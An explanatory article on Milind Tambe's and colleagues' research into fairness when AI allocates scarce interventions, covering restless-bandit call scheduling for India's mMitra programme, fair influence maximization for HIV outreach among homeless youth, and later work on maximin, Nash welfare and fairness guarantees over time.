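# Milind Tambe on fairness when AI allocates scarce help

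## Why can an AI that does the most good overall neglect some groups, and what has Tambe said about it?

Milind Tambe, a computer scientist at Harvard University and Google Research, builds AI systems for deciding where limited help should go. His earlier work was in security. From 2007, police at Los Angeles International Airport used his team's software to plan checkpoints and dog patrols that an attacker could not predict. The team has also worked on public health since 2015, and it helps park rangers in Uganda and Cambodia find poachers' traps.

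In all of these settings there are too few staff, and the software looks for the plan that does the most good in total, measured for example by how many health messages people listen to or how many young people learn how to avoid HIV. The total doesn't show how the benefits are distributed. If a group is small, hard to reach or slow to respond, the plan with the largest total may leave that group out altogether. Tambe and various co-authors have looked for ways to prevent this without reducing the total much.

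### A thousand calls a week

The clearest case is mMitra, an Indian programme run by the Mumbai nonprofit ARMMAN. It sends new and expectant mothers a two-minute recorded health message every week until the baby turns one, but 30 to 40 percent of them listen little or drop out. ARMMAN's health workers can phone some of these mothers to try to persuade them to keep listening. The programme has about 200,000 mothers at a time, and the workers can make only about 1,000 such calls a week. Tambe gave these figures in the World Bank talk *AI for Social Impact* on 1 May 2025.

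AIhub's *#AAAI2024 invited talk* (2024) gives the same enrolment and call numbers from a lecture the year before. Tambe repeats them in *AI and network intervention for HIV prevention*, slides dated 3 March 2026, so they are best read as an approximate description of the programme's scale rather than a new count. *Making every call count*, a mid-2025 Google post by Tambe and Taneja, gives the number of mMitra participants as 350,000. In the World Bank talk, 350,000 is the number of mothers the AI system had served since April 2022, which is probably what the post means too.

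At one call a week for every 200 women, health workers would need 200 weeks to call everyone once, but a mother stays in the programme for at most about 92 weeks (a full pregnancy plus a year). So even if they never called anyone twice, fewer than half of the mothers would ever get a call.

### How the software ranks the mothers

Tambe's team treats the weekly choice as a restless bandit, a model for repeatedly sharing a limited number of interventions among many people whose condition keeps changing. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", where a gambler chooses which arms to pull. Here each mother is an arm. In any week she is in a good state if she has been listening and a bad state if she hasn't. Health workers can call her or leave her alone, and her chances of changing state depend on which they do. In Tambe's illustration for the World Bank, a mother in the bad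 state has a 0.8 chance of moving to the good state if she gets a call and a 0.2 chance if she doesn't. The bandit is "restless" because mothers can change state whether or not anyone calls them.

The aim is to have as many mothers as possible in the good state over time, within the weekly budget of calls. Finding the best schedule for 200,000 mothers is far too hard to compute, so the team gives each mother a score called the Whittle index. Suppose the programme earned a bonus for every week it did not call a certain mother. Her Whittle index is the size of bonus that would make calling her and not calling her equally good in the long run. The index is high for a mother if a call would change a lot, and near zero if she would do much the same either way. Each week the health workers call the 1,000 mothers with the highest scores.

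Nobody knows a new mother's chances of changing state in advance, so the software must predict them from facts such as her age, income and education. Few women had received a call, so there was little data on the effects of calls. *Using ML to Boost Engagement with a Maternal and Child Health Program* (Taneja and Tambe, 2022) describes how the team addressed this by sorting past participants into clusters with similar listening habits and assigning each new mother to a cluster based on her background. Her place in the queue therefore depends partly on how earlier participants with similar backgrounds behaved.

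In a simple example, a program can call only one of two women each week. A call raises the first woman's chance of listening to that week's message from 0.5 to 0.9 and the second woman's from 0.1 to 0.3, and the effect is gone by the following week. Calling the first woman adds an average of 0.4 messages heard, and calling the second adds 0.2. A system that maximizes total listening will call the first woman every week, because the numbers stay the same. The second woman never gets a call, even though she was less likely to listen in the first place.

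That calculation doesn't take groups into account. But suppose the second woman works late shifts or shares a phone with her husband's family, as do thousands of others in the programme. If that is why calls help her less, they will help the others less too, and the software will pass over the whole group for the same reason.

Maximizing the total can also benefit the worst-off. If the call had raised the second woman's chance from 0.1 to 0.7, the system would have picked her every week. Maximizing the total hurts the worst-off only where help does less for them than for others, and it takes data to tell whether that is true in a given programme.

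### The same problem in a social network

Tambe's work on HIV prevention uses a different model. In *AI for Social Good* (2022), a podcast from ADM+S, an Australian research centre on automated decision-making, Tambe said that around 6,000 young people sleep on the streets of Los Angeles each night, with HIV rates ten times those of the housed population. Shelters cannot talk to all of them, so social workers train a few "peer leaders" and count on them to tell their friends, who may then tell their own friends.

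Computer scientists use the term influence maximization for choosing the few people who receive the information first, called seeds, so that it reaches as many others as possible. The model needs a map of friendships and the probability that someone who has the information will pass it on to a given friend. Tambe used 0.4 as an example but stressed that in practice nobody knows the true figure.

Seeds have diminishing returns when they share friends. Someone with one friend among the seeds has a 0.4 chance of hearing from a seed directly. With two such friends the chance is 0.64 (1 − 0.6 × 0.6), so the second seed adds only 0.24. The best seeds are therefore somewhat spread out, because at some point a seed who reaches new people adds more than another seed with the same friends.

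But that point can come late for a small group. Suppose several popular young people all have the same ten friends, and elsewhere in the network there is a trio made up of one person with two friends. If we count only the seeds and the friends they tell directly, the first seed in the large circle reaches 5 people on average, the second adds 3.4, the third 2.4 and the fourth just under 1.9. A seed in the trio would add 1.8. The trio therefore doesn't get a seed until the fifth, and a shelter that can train only four people leaves it out. Tambe took up this problem with Alan Tsang and others in a 2019 paper on group fairness in networks.

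### What would count as fair?

Fairness can mean more than one thing, even when a health worker has only two women to consider and one call to make each week. One meaning is equality of allocation, or giving people or groups similar chances of receiving an intervention. The health worker could do this by calling the women in alternate weeks. Another is equity of outcomes, or allocating interventions so that groups end up with similar results. The closest the health worker can get to similar results is to call the second woman every week.

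| Who gets the weekly call | First woman's average chance of listening | Second woman's average chance of listening | Messages heard in ten weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First woman, every week | 0.9 | 0.1 | 10 |
| Each woman in turn | 0.7 | 0.2 | 9 |
| Second woman, every week | 0.5 | 0.3 | 8 |

With no calls, the women's chances of listening would be 0.5 and 0.1, a gap of 0.4. Taking turns gives both the same number of calls but widens the gap to 0.5, because each call does more for the first woman. Giving people equal help can therefore leave them further apart than giving them none. Calling only the second woman narrows the gap to 0.2, but the women then listen to two fewer messages than the ten the programme could have achieved.

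A third idea, maximin fairness, makes the result for the worst-off person or group as good as possible. With one call a week it picks the same plan as equity of outcomes, since the second woman is worst off whatever happens and 0.3 is the best she can get. The two ideas can lead to different plans if the health worker has a second call to make and can ring each woman only once a week. Calling both women gives 0.9 and 0.3. Maximin allows this, because the second woman is still doing as well as she can. But the gap is now 0.6, so a rule based only on the gap would have the health worker make just one call. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection, and it is one reason to prefer rules based on how the worst-off are doing over rules based on the gap between people.

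### Reaching people whom AI has passed by

Most of what Tambe has said in public about underserved people concerns whether AI reaches them at all. INFORMS (2021) reported that Tambe, speaking at the 2021 meeting of a professional society for operations research, described the goal as letting local communities and nonprofits benefit directly from advances in AI. In the ADM+S podcast of July 2022, he said that the benefits of AI have largely been "confined to a smaller section of the planet" and that researchers should give nonprofits the tools rather than act as gatekeepers.

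He also gave a practical reason why some communities come last. He said students complain to him that there are no clean data sets for work with marginalized people. His answer is that missing data is part of this work and the methods have to handle it. For the HIV project, this meant choosing peer leaders after asking only roughly 15 percent of the young people at a shelter who their friends were.

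Tambe has made similar points more recently. He told the magazine Business Today in June 2025 that "AI cannot be parachuted into communities." *How AI is revolutionising maternal health* (Dixit, 2025) quotes him crediting ARMMAN's local knowledge, call-centre staff and medical expertise, and describing the purpose of such systems as "doing more with less". In the World Bank talk a month earlier, he mentioned a newer barrier, that the language models his team was testing worked adequately in Hindi but less well in some other Indian languages.

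Getting help to a population that has had little of it leaves open who within that population should come first. A programme could serve only poor mothers and still pass over the poorest of them every week.

### Fairness among the people a programme serves

Tambe's remarks on that second matter appear to be rare outside the research papers. The most concrete early one is in a 2022 post by Taneja and Tambe, who compared the women receiving calls with all the women in the programme. The shares in each income bracket roughly matched, except that the model favoured women with lower incomes and women with no formal education. This is somewhat reassuring, and it shows that maximizing a total need not work against the poor. But the comparison covers only who received calls, not whether poorer women ended up listening as much as the others. ARMMAN also does not collect data on caste or religion for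 mMitra, so nobody could run the same check for those.

Tambe commented most fully at the World Bank in May 2025. During his talk, he said that the deployed system "treats everybody equally", in the sense that the call goes to whoever needs it most according to the Whittle index. But the index measures how much a call would achieve. In the example above, it would rank the first woman ahead of the second, who needs the call more in any ordinary sense of the word. ARMMAN says more directly on its website that the model selects women for calls "based on the likelihood of success". The system applies the same formula to everyone, which is different from allocating calls equally or achieving equitable outcomes.

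Gaurav Nayyar, the World Bank economist who responded to the talk, asked whether the system was targeting the people most likely to respond or those most in need. Later, after an audience member asked about bias, Tambe repeated that the team had checked for bias by income and education, and said it was developing algorithms to deal with biases that might arise. He declined to choose between Nayyar's two options, saying that computer scientists know how to build algorithms to a specification, but that deciding between greatest need and greatest benefit is outside their expertise: "somebody has to set the right objective function for us."

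His team has been working on a way for managers to set such priorities themselves. Tambe explained that if ARMMAN wanted to favour low-income families, it would have to call him or a student to change the code. In the version the team was testing in simulation, a manager types the request in plain language and a language model proposes new reward functions, such as doubling the reward for calls to low-income mothers or raising it by 20 percent. The slides from March 2026 list similar requests, including slight priority for late-shift workers and priority for "technologically challenged" mothers at ARMMAN, and equity among key districts in a plan to place health posts in Ethiopia. Tambe presents each as an addition to the main goal, which is still to maximize total benefit. The notice for another talk that month, *Generative AI for Global Social Impact* at Georgia Tech, describes the purpose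 as making sure that optimization reflects "real-world priorities".

Extra weight of this sort does not by itself guarantee that someone gets help. Suppose the second woman in the example has a low income. If her listening counts for 20 percent more, a call to her is worth 0.24 against the first woman's 0.4, so she still never gets one. If it counts double, the two calls are worth the same. If it counts more than double, the first woman never gets a call. A manager who asked for "some priority" would need these numbers to predict the effect, which is presumably why the team's tool simulates each option before picking one.

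It is reasonable to leave the decision to the nonprofit, since ARMMAN surely knows more about mothers in Mumbai than a computer scientist in Massachusetts does. But the software's default then matters a lot, because if ARMMAN doesn't ask for anything, the software will keep maximizing the total while the second woman waits.

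## How can outreach through a social network reach every group?

The shelter with four peer leaders to train leaves out the trio, although including it would only reduce the average number of people the information reaches from 12.7 to 12.6. Software that only maximizes the total will always leave the trio out in this case, so somebody has to specify what the trio should get.

*Group-Fairness in Influence Maximization* (2019), by Tsang, Wilder, Tambe and two colleagues, proposes two ways for outreach through a social network to reach every group. Both define groups by traits such as race, sex or sexual orientation, and one person can belong to several groups.

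### Two definitions of a fair share

The first definition is maximin fairness. For a set of seeds A, let Iᵢ(A) be the average number of people in group i whom the information reaches, and |Cᵢ| the size of the group. The score of A is the smallest fraction reached in any group:

U(A) = minᵢ Iᵢ(A) / |Cᵢ|

The software looks for the set of seeds with the highest score and breaks ties by choosing the set with the largest total. Tsang and colleagues connect this rule with the legal concept of disparate impact. Roughly, a policy treats a group unfairly if that group's success rate is much lower than that of other groups. A public agency that must avoid disparate impact might therefore prefer maximin.

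Their second definition, diversity constraints, comes from game theory. Suppose a group left the programme, took its proportional share of the seeds and spread the information only among its own members. Nobody should be able to do better that way than by staying. If there are k seeds and |V| people in the whole network, group i's share is

kᵢ = ⌈k |Cᵢ| / |V|⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. The rule then requires, for every group i, that

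Iᵢ(A) ≥ the most people group i could reach alone with kᵢ seeds

Among the seed sets that pass, the software chooses the one that reaches the most people in total. A small, close-knit group can have a stronger claim to outreach under this rule than a large, scattered one.

### Finding seeds that satisfy the rules

Software for influence maximization usually picks seeds greedily, each time choosing the person who adds the most to the total reached by those already picked. Because seeds have diminishing returns, this method always achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of the best possible total.

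Fairness rules break the guarantee because a later seed can add more than an earlier one, which is the opposite of diminishing returns. Suppose there are two groups of two people, none of whom know each other, and one person in each group is a seed. Half of each group has the information, so the maximin score is 0.5. A third seed leaves the score at 0.5 because the other group is still half reached, and a fourth raises it to 1. A method that looks only one seed ahead counts the third seed as adding nothing, even though the fourth raises the score only because the third is already in place.

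Each group's result still has diminishing returns, so Tsang and colleagues give each group a target and look for k seeds that meet all the targets at once. For maximin, the target is the same fraction for every group, and the software adjusts it to find the highest one it can meet. For diversity constraints, each group's target is what the group could reach alone. The total also has a target, which the software raises as far as it can.

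The algorithm starts everyone with a zero probability of being a seed and raises these probabilities in many small steps. Before each step, it compares every group's result with its target. Groups far below their targets get more weight, so the step favours people who can reach them. Groups that have nearly met their targets drop out of the calculation. At the end, the algorithm converts the probabilities into a set of k seeds.

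With 100 steps, each step closes at least about a hundredth of each group's remaining gap to its target. After all 100, at most about 37 percent of the original gap is left (0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 1/e), so each group gets at least about 63 percent of its target. The best earlier method that was fast enough for practical use guaranteed (1 − 1/e)², or about 40 percent. The new guarantee approaches 63 percent only when there are many more seeds than groups, and it assumes that some set of seeds can meet all the targets.

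### What fairness can cost

The price of fairness is the greatest achievable total divided by the total under a fairness rule. Tsang and colleagues prove that this ratio has no upper limit for either of their rules.

Their maximin proof uses a network like the following. One popular person has 100 friends who don't know each other. Elsewhere, Ana and Ben know only each other. Ana is the only member of a minority, and the other 102 people form the majority. The shelter can train one person, and anyone who has the information passes it to each friend with probability p = 0.1.

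Training the popular person reaches 11 people on average (1 + 100 × 0.1), but Ana has no chance of hearing anything. Training Ana reaches all of the minority but only about 0.1 percent of the majority, since Ben has a one-in-ten chance of hearing from her. Training Ben reaches about 1 percent of the majority and gives Ana a 10 percent chance of hearing from him. Maximin therefore selects Ben, because 1 percent is the best available result for the worst-off group. Training him reaches 1.1 people on average, so the price of fairness is 10 (11 ÷ 1.1). If the popular person had 1,000 friends, the price of fairness would be about 92.

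Adding one person to a second group can raise the price of fairness, even though one seed can then count for both groups. In the same network, suppose the popular person and Ben form a small group, and Ana and the 100 friends form a large one. Neither group contains two people who know each other, so each group on its own could reach just one person with its one seed. Training the popular person satisfies the diversity constraints, since it reaches one person in the small group and ten in the large one. The total is 11, and the price of fairness is 1 while no one belongs to both groups.

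Suppose Ana also identifies with the small group. She and Ben are linked, so the small group could reach 1.1 people alone. Training the popular person still reaches only 1 person in that group, which is no longer enough. Only Ana satisfies both groups as the seed, and choosing her lowers the total to 1.1. The price of fairness rises from 1 to 10, even though nobody's friendships have changed.

### Tests on simulated outreach

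Worst cases like these may be rare. Tsang and colleagues tested their methods on four friendship networks collected for HIV prevention, each with 60 to 70 homeless young people. They chose 15 seeds, set p at 0.1 and ran each method 30 times per network. They compared groups by birth sex, gender identity, race and sexual orientation.

The greedy method was the least fair on both measures. When they divided the young people by sexual orientation, it gave one minority group a single seed in one run and none in the others, so the worst-off group's result was close to zero. Diversity constraints reduced the average shortfall, measured against what groups could have reached alone, by about 55 to 65 percent, and did nearly as well as maximin for the worst-off group. Maximin did surprisingly badly on the shortfalls, probably because it used many seeds on poorly connected groups. The price of fairness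 was only 1.05 to 1.15, and was higher for maximin than for diversity constraints.

Judging by the statistics in the paper, the price of fairness could not have gone much above 1.5 under any rule, so the low figure is only limited reassurance. The densest of the four networks seems to have had at most about 80 friendships, and with p at 0.1, only about eight of them would carry the information. Any 15 seeds would reach at least 15 people (themselves) and on average no more than about 23. Most of the people reached were seeds, so this was largely a test of who gets trained. Tsang and colleagues do say that varying p and the number of seeds made little difference.

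They also used 20 artificial networks of 500 people, modelled on an obesity-prevention programme in California's Antelope Valley, with 25 seeds. The price of maximin was above 1.4 when they grouped people by region, and the other prices were below 1.2. When they grouped people by gender, the greedy method was slightly better than the fair ones even for the worst-off group, because men and women were well mixed. When they grouped people by region and ethnicity together, the greedy method missed one group completely in every run.

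All of these tests simulated how information spreads. The homeless young people and their friendships were real, but the friendships in Antelope Valley were simulated too. Field trials with homeless youth are separate from these tests.

### Where the two rules go wrong

In one example, two groups of 200 people have no links between them. The connected group has ten popular members, each with 19 friends of their own. Nobody in the isolated group has any friends in the network. There are ten seeds, and p is again 0.1. Counting the seed, a popular seed reaches 2.9 people on average and an isolated seed reaches one.

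| Rule | Seeds in connected group | Seeds in isolated group | Connected group reached | Isolated group reached | Total people | Price of fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest total | 10 | 0 | 14.5% | 0% | 29 | 1 |
| Diversity constraints | 5 | 5 | 7.3% | 2.5% | 19.5 | 1.49 |
| Maximin | 3 | 7 | 4.4% | 3.5% | 15.7 | 1.85 |

Maximin puts seven of the ten seeds where the information spreads no further, which is why Tsang and colleagues wanted a second rule. Diversity constraints avoid some of this waste, but they allow the isolated group to do about a third as well as the other, because it could not have done better alone. This rule gives the weakest claim to outreach to people with few connections, who may well need it most.

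Rounding up can also make the groups' shares add up to more seeds than there are. If there are two equal groups with no links between them and only one seed, each group's share is half a seed, which rounds up to one. Each group is then entitled to have at least one person reached, but the seed can only be in one group, so no choice satisfies both. The same happens at the shelter with four peer leaders, where the trio's share rounds up to one and the large circle's to four, for a total of five. With six groups, the rounded shares can exceed the actual number of seeds by up to five. This may be one reason the shortfalls in the experiments did not fall to zero.

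Rounding down isn't obviously better. In a network of 65 people with 15 seeds, a group of four has a share of 0.92 seeds, which would round down to zero, so the group wouldn't be entitled to any.

### An adjustable rule

Tambe and another set of co-authors later proposed a method that lets planners choose how much inequality to accept. Rahmattalabi, Jabbari and colleagues (2020), in *Fair Influence Maximization*, borrow a formula that economists use to compare distributions of income. If uᵢ is the fraction of group i that the information reaches and Nᵢ is the size of the group, the score to maximize is

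W = Σᵢ Nᵢ uᵢ^α / α

with α below 1. When α is exactly 0, the formula uses Nᵢ log uᵢ instead. With α close to 1, the score is almost the plain total. As α falls, reaching another person in a badly served group counts for more. In the example with two groups of 200, setting α to 0.5 gives the connected group seven of the ten seeds. It gets five at α = 0, four at α = −1 and three at α = −2, which is the maximin answer.

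Rahmattalabi and colleagues defend the formula with six principles. Three are that helping one group without hurting another is always an improvement, that the names of the groups don't matter, and that the units of measurement don't matter. The fourth is that a group that does equally well under two plans should not affect the choice between them. The fifth favours moving benefits from better-off to worse-off groups if the worse-off gain at least as much as the better-off lose. The sixth is that one plan is better than another if its total is at least as large and the gap between its best- and worst-off groups is smaller.

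Maximin violates three of these principles and diversity constraints violate five. The new formula satisfies all but the sixth, and the paper proves that no formula can satisfy all six in every network. In its example, one plan reaches 30, 70 and 80 people in three groups of 100, and another reaches 34, 60 and 86. Both reach 180 people in total, and the formula ranks the second plan higher, although its gap between the best-off and worst-off groups is 52 instead of 50. This conflict can arise only if there are friendships between groups. It's debatable whether ranking the second plan higher is a flaw, since that plan reaches four more people in the worst-off group.

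The formula also restores diminishing returns, so the simple greedy method works again. But the usual 63 percent guarantee requires a score that starts at zero, and this one does only when α is between 0 and 1. For stricter settings, the evidence comes from experiments. One set used six networks of 124 to 296 homeless young people, grouped by race. The average results with 30 seeds are below, with the paper's percentage losses converted to prices.

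| Rule | Gap between best- and worst-served groups, in percentage points | Price of fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Largest total | 15.7 | 1 |
| Diversity constraints | 8.2 | 1.15 |
| Maximin | 2.0 | 1.12 |
| Adjustable rule, α = 0 | 4.3 | 1.03 |
| Adjustable rule, α = −5 | 2.4 | 1.04 |

With α at −5, the gap between groups is nearly as small as under maximin, and the loss in total reach is about a third as large. The smaller loss may be partly due to the software, because the researchers used the greedy method for their own rule and Tsang and colleagues' algorithm for the other two.

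The price of fairness was much higher in a simulation of landslide warnings in Sitka, Alaska, with 5,940 residents in 16 groups, where the price of maximin rose above 1.6. With the adjustable rule, planners could choose anything from a gap of 26 points at a price of about 1.05 to a gap of 4 points at about 1.56. Nobody had mapped the town's friendships, so the researchers used 14 interviews to estimate how connected each group was.

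### When trained people don't turn up

These methods all assume that every seed does the job. *Exploring Algorithmic Fairness in Robust Graph Covering Problems* (Rahmattalabi, Vayanos, Tambe and colleagues, 2020; first released in 2019) drops this assumption. A programme trains some people to watch for signs of suicide among their friends, but a certain number of them may then be unavailable. The method maximizes how many people have at least one available trained friend in the worst case, while making the worst-off racial group's coverage as high as possible.

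They tested it on five networks of homeless young people. In the worst case on one network, a method without fairness rules covered 88 percent of white and 33 percent of Hispanic young people. The fair method raised these to 90 and 44 percent, but coverage of mixed-race young people fell from 95 to 85 percent. Across the main tests, the price of fairness was at most about 1.07. It tended to rise with the number of people who might be unavailable, because each small group then needs spare helpers of its own.

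### Later answers

Researchers outside Tambe's circle have since made maximin practical for much larger networks. The algorithm in *Efficient Approximation Algorithms for Fair Influence Maximization under Maximin Constraint* (Rui, Fang and colleagues, 2025) first lists the best seeds for each group separately, then repeatedly takes the next name that most helps the worst-off group. On a network of 168,000 users of the streaming site Twitch, this took about 45 minutes, against almost 14 hours for a simpler fair method. The price of fairness was at most about 1.04 on the social networks tested, but it reached 1.28 on a protein network with a minority of about 3 percent. Most of the social networks had two groups of similar size, and on those ordinary influence maximization was already nearly as fair.

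Du, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Procedural and Outcome Fairness in Seed Allocation for Influence Maximization*, examine the conflict between equality of allocation and equity of outcomes. In their example network, no choice of seeds achieves both. One group is three mutual friends, and the other is two friends and a loner. Each seed gives one unit of benefit to itself and to each friend. With one seed per group, the first group averages 1 unit per person and the second at most 2/3. Adding the loner as a second seed equalizes the averages, but then the second group has twice as many seeds as the first.

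A larger network offers more choice of whom to seed. On Pokec, a social network with 1.6 million users in their data, they gave men and women equal shares of the seeds and varied only which men and women they picked. This nearly eliminated the gap in outcomes and kept 99 percent of the total benefit. On some artificial networks, equal shares left a gap whichever people they picked. Their main model adds up the benefit from every seeded friend, so hearing the same information twice counts as twice the benefit, which seems wrong for HIV advice.

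Most of this research also assumes that information passes between two people at a time, but young people at a shelter often talk in groups. *Fair Influence Maximization in Hypergraphs* (Abhelakh, Mao and Wang, 2026) extends the problem to group interactions. On seven real networks, its method reached about as many people as leading methods that ignore fairness, with much smaller differences between communities.

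None of this helps when there are two separate groups and only one seed. In *Fairness in Influence Maximization through Randomization*, Becker, D'Angelo and colleagues (2020) compare this to a mother with one treat and two children, and propose a lottery. A coin toss gives each group a 50 percent chance of getting the seed. Their lottery algorithms guarantee close to 63 percent of the best possible maximin result even when groups outnumber seeds, which methods that pick a fixed set of seeds cannot do.

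The lottery gives groups equal chances, but one group still gets nothing after the draw. The method also matches the intended number of seeds only on average, so a shelter with money to train four people might draw five. A lottery is easier to defend if the shelter trains new peer leaders every few months, because the group that loses this time will probably win before long.

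## How can repeated interventions be shared fairly over time?

A programme that offers help every day has many chances to reach everyone, but the usual bandit software keeps choosing the same people. Prins, Mate and colleagues (2020), in *Incorporating Healthcare Motivated Constraints in Restless Bandit Based Resource Allocation*, found this in a simulation of tuberculosis care in India. Patients there must take antibiotics every day for months, and many stop once they feel better. Each day a health worker phones a few patients to encourage them, and these calls are the worker's only way to learn whether they have been taking their pills.

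The team, which included Tambe, gave 500 simulated patients randomly chosen habits and had the software pick 25 of them to call each day for 180 days. When it always picked the patients with the highest Whittle indices, about 76 percent of the patients never got a call. The rest got one every four or five days on average. A rotation would have reached everyone every 20 days.

Their remedy lets the health worker set a maximum gap between calls. Each day the software first schedules anyone about to reach that limit, then gives the remaining calls to the people with the highest Whittle indices. With a gap of 60 days, the programme kept 89 percent of the benefit that calls brought without the rule. With a gap of 20 days it kept only 56 percent, because the guarantee used up every call and left none to assign by Whittle index.

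Guaranteeing every patient a call at least every 60 days takes up only about eight of the 25 daily calls, but it changed little for the patients doing worst. About 121 of the 500 took their pills on 36 days or fewer, with or without the rule. Everyone got a call under the rule, but three guaranteed calls in six months are probably too few to change a habit.

### Guaranteeing everyone a turn

Li and Varakantham (2022) argue in *Efficient Resource Allocation with Fairness Constraints in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* that someone who gets no help may slip into a state where a single intervention does little. That lowers the person's Whittle index, so the software becomes even less likely to choose them. The same can happen to a whole community. In their simulation of 100 arms with ten interventions per step, almost half the arms got no help in 1,000 steps, while 30 percent got help more than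 50 times.

Li and Varakantham's rule requires a minimum number of interventions for each person in every period of a set length. If someone's period is about to end and they are still short of the minimum, they replace the lowest-ranked person on the day's list. Li and Varakantham prove that, under certain conditions on how people respond, waiting until the last moment is the best way to meet the rule. A programme can also apply the minimum to a community, but this is a weaker guarantee because one member could receive all the required help.

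The rule reduced total benefit only a little when each arm was due two interventions every 30 steps or more, but a lot when it was due two every 15. The larger loss is to be expected, because giving 100 arms two interventions each takes 200 interventions, and only 150 are available in 15 steps.

Herlihy, Prins and colleagues (2021), in *Planning to Fairly Allocate*, guarantee a chance instead of a turn. Their method, ProbFair, gives each person a fixed probability of receiving help at every step, never below a floor that the programme sets. Suppose a person in the bad state has a chance g of moving to the good state at each step, and a person in the good state has a chance l of slipping back. Over time, that person spends a share

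g / (g + l)

of the steps in the good state. Help raises g and lowers l, so the software can work out how much each person would gain from a higher probability. It then sets the probabilities to maximize the total without breaking the floor, and holds a draw at each step that always selects exactly as many people as the budget allows.

They tested this on 100 simulated people with 20 interventions per step for 180 steps, or 36 each if shared equally. A floor of ten expected interventions per person kept 89 percent of the benefit of the usual Whittle policy. A floor of 18 kept 81 percent, and simple rotation kept 57 percent. Unlike a deadline, however, a minimum chance of help doesn't guarantee it within a set time. A floor of 18 works out to a one-in-ten chance at each step, so someone with only that minimum chance has about a 4 percent chance of going without help for any given 30 steps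 (0.9³⁰).

Herlihy and colleagues prefer equal opportunity to equal outcomes because a programme controls who gets help but can only influence the outcome. Some people are much more likely than others to stick to a treatment, and making their results equal could greatly reduce the total benefit. They also point out that clinicians find it distressing to deny a patient any treatment and may not accept software that makes them do it. Patients have little reason to join a programme that will never help them.

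### The case for balancing results

Killian, Jain and colleagues, again including Tambe, take the other side in *Equitable Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (2023). Their example is a diabetes programme that has a few blood-sugar monitors to send out each month. A monitor quickly lowers blood sugar in patients who are comfortable with technology. Others respond more slowly. A third group dislikes technology but is self-motivated, and improves with or without a monitor.

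Software that maximizes total benefit favours the quick responders. Giving every patient an equal chance sends some monitors to self-motivated patients, who would have improved anyway. Slow responders need a monitor for roughly twice as long as quick responders to reach a healthy level, and neither approach takes this into account. If the purpose of the programme is health, fairness should be measured by patients' health rather than by the number of monitors they receive.

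This is a good objection to strict rotation, but a low floor wastes only a small part of the budget. A floor also protects individuals, whereas Killian and colleagues balance the average results of groups. Within each group they still choose people by Whittle index, so one slow responder could wait indefinitely while the group's average looks fine. A programme could do both by giving each group a budget and each person a maximum gap between interventions.

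### Dividing the budget between groups

In Killian and colleagues' method, an outer calculation divides the interventions available at each step among the groups, and an inner one assigns each group's share to the members with the highest Whittle indices.

To divide the budget, the software has to predict V(b), the total benefit a group would get over the whole period from b interventions per step. An exact answer would take far too long to compute, so the software uses an upper bound, calculated by letting the group use more than b interventions at some steps and fewer at others, as long as the average is b. The software can then do the calculation for each person separately and add up the results.

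For maximin fairness, the researchers use a procedure called water-filling. Every group starts with no interventions. At each step, the software gives one intervention to the group with the lowest predicted average and recalculates that group's result, until the budget runs out.

Their other goal is maximum Nash welfare, which means making the product of the groups' outcomes as large as possible. For a given total, the product is larger when the outcomes are more equal. For example, 5 and 5 have a product of 25, while 9 and 1 have a product of 9. Maximizing a product is the same as maximizing the sum of the logarithms, so the software can again work greedily, giving each intervention to the group whose result would grow by the largest proportion.

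In the paper's example, there are two units of budget, and the groups' results are

V₁ = 2b + 1 and V₂ = 4(b + 1)

Without help, group 1 gets 1 and group 2 gets 4. Each unit adds 2 to group 1 or 4 to group 2, so maximizing the total gives both units to group 2. Water-filling gives the first unit to group 1, and because that raises group 1 only to 3, still below 4, it gets the second unit too. Under Nash welfare, the first unit goes to group 1 because it would triple that group's result but only double group 2's. The second goes to group 2 because it would double that group's result but raise group 1's by only two-thirds, from 3 to 5.

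| Goal | Units for group 1 | Units for group 2 | Results | Total | Product | Gini index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total benefit | 0 | 2 | 1 and 12 | 13 | 12 | 0.42 |
| Maximum Nash welfare | 1 | 1 | 3 and 8 | 11 | 24 | 0.23 |
| Maximin | 2 | 0 | 5 and 4 | 9 | 20 | 0.06 |

The Gini index, which Killian and colleagues use to measure inequality between groups' averages, comes from the differences between every pair of results:

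G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n² x̄)

where n is the number of groups and x̄ their mean. It is 0 when all results are equal and can approach 1 only when there are many groups. With two groups it cannot exceed 0.5, so 0.42 is very unequal. The price of fairness in the example is 1.18 for Nash welfare and 1.44 for maximin.

### Why Nash welfare favours small groups

Suppose there are two groups of identical people, one of 10 and one of 40. Each person gets a benefit of 1 without help and 2 with it, and the programme can help ten people. Helping one person raises the small group's total from 10 to 11, or by 10 percent, and the large group's from 40 to 41, or by 2.5 percent. The percentage gain remains larger in the small group until all ten of its members have help, so nobody in the large group gets any.

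Using averages instead of totals doesn't solve this, because dividing a group's result by its size leaves the proportional gains unchanged. Killian and colleagues' software therefore copies randomly chosen members of the small group until both groups are the same size, divides the budget, and then scales each group's share back to its real size. In the example, both groups have 40 members after the copying and get five interventions each. After scaling, the small group's share is a quarter of the large group's, so the small group gets two of the ten interventions and the large group gets eight, and one person in five gets help in each.

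### What the simulations found

Killian and colleagues ran each simulation for 20 steps and repeated it 25 times with different random draws. One simulation had 100 people in five invented groups. With 20 interventions per step, maximin made the groups' results about 20 times more equal than the usual policy, measured by the Gini index. Nash welfare, with the correction for group size, made them about 10 times more equal. Neither method reduced the total by much.

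With 33 interventions per step, maximin became wasteful. People in two of the groups had a 40 percent chance of being in the good state whether they got help or not. Once the other groups were above 40 percent, water-filling gave every further intervention to those two groups, where it had no effect. Nash welfare avoided this because an intervention that does nothing brings no proportional gain.

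A second simulation modelled 200 mothers in a telephone health programme, with 60 calls a week. Calls helped only mothers at a middle level of engagement. On average, a call moved such a mother to the top level with a probability of 0.75 in the most responsive group and 0.25 in the least responsive. The fair policies made results two to four times more equal and reduced the total by at most 15 percent. But the simulated programme could call 30 percent of the mothers every week, whereas mMitra can call about 0.5 percent, so the simulation doesn't measure the trade-off when help is that scarce.

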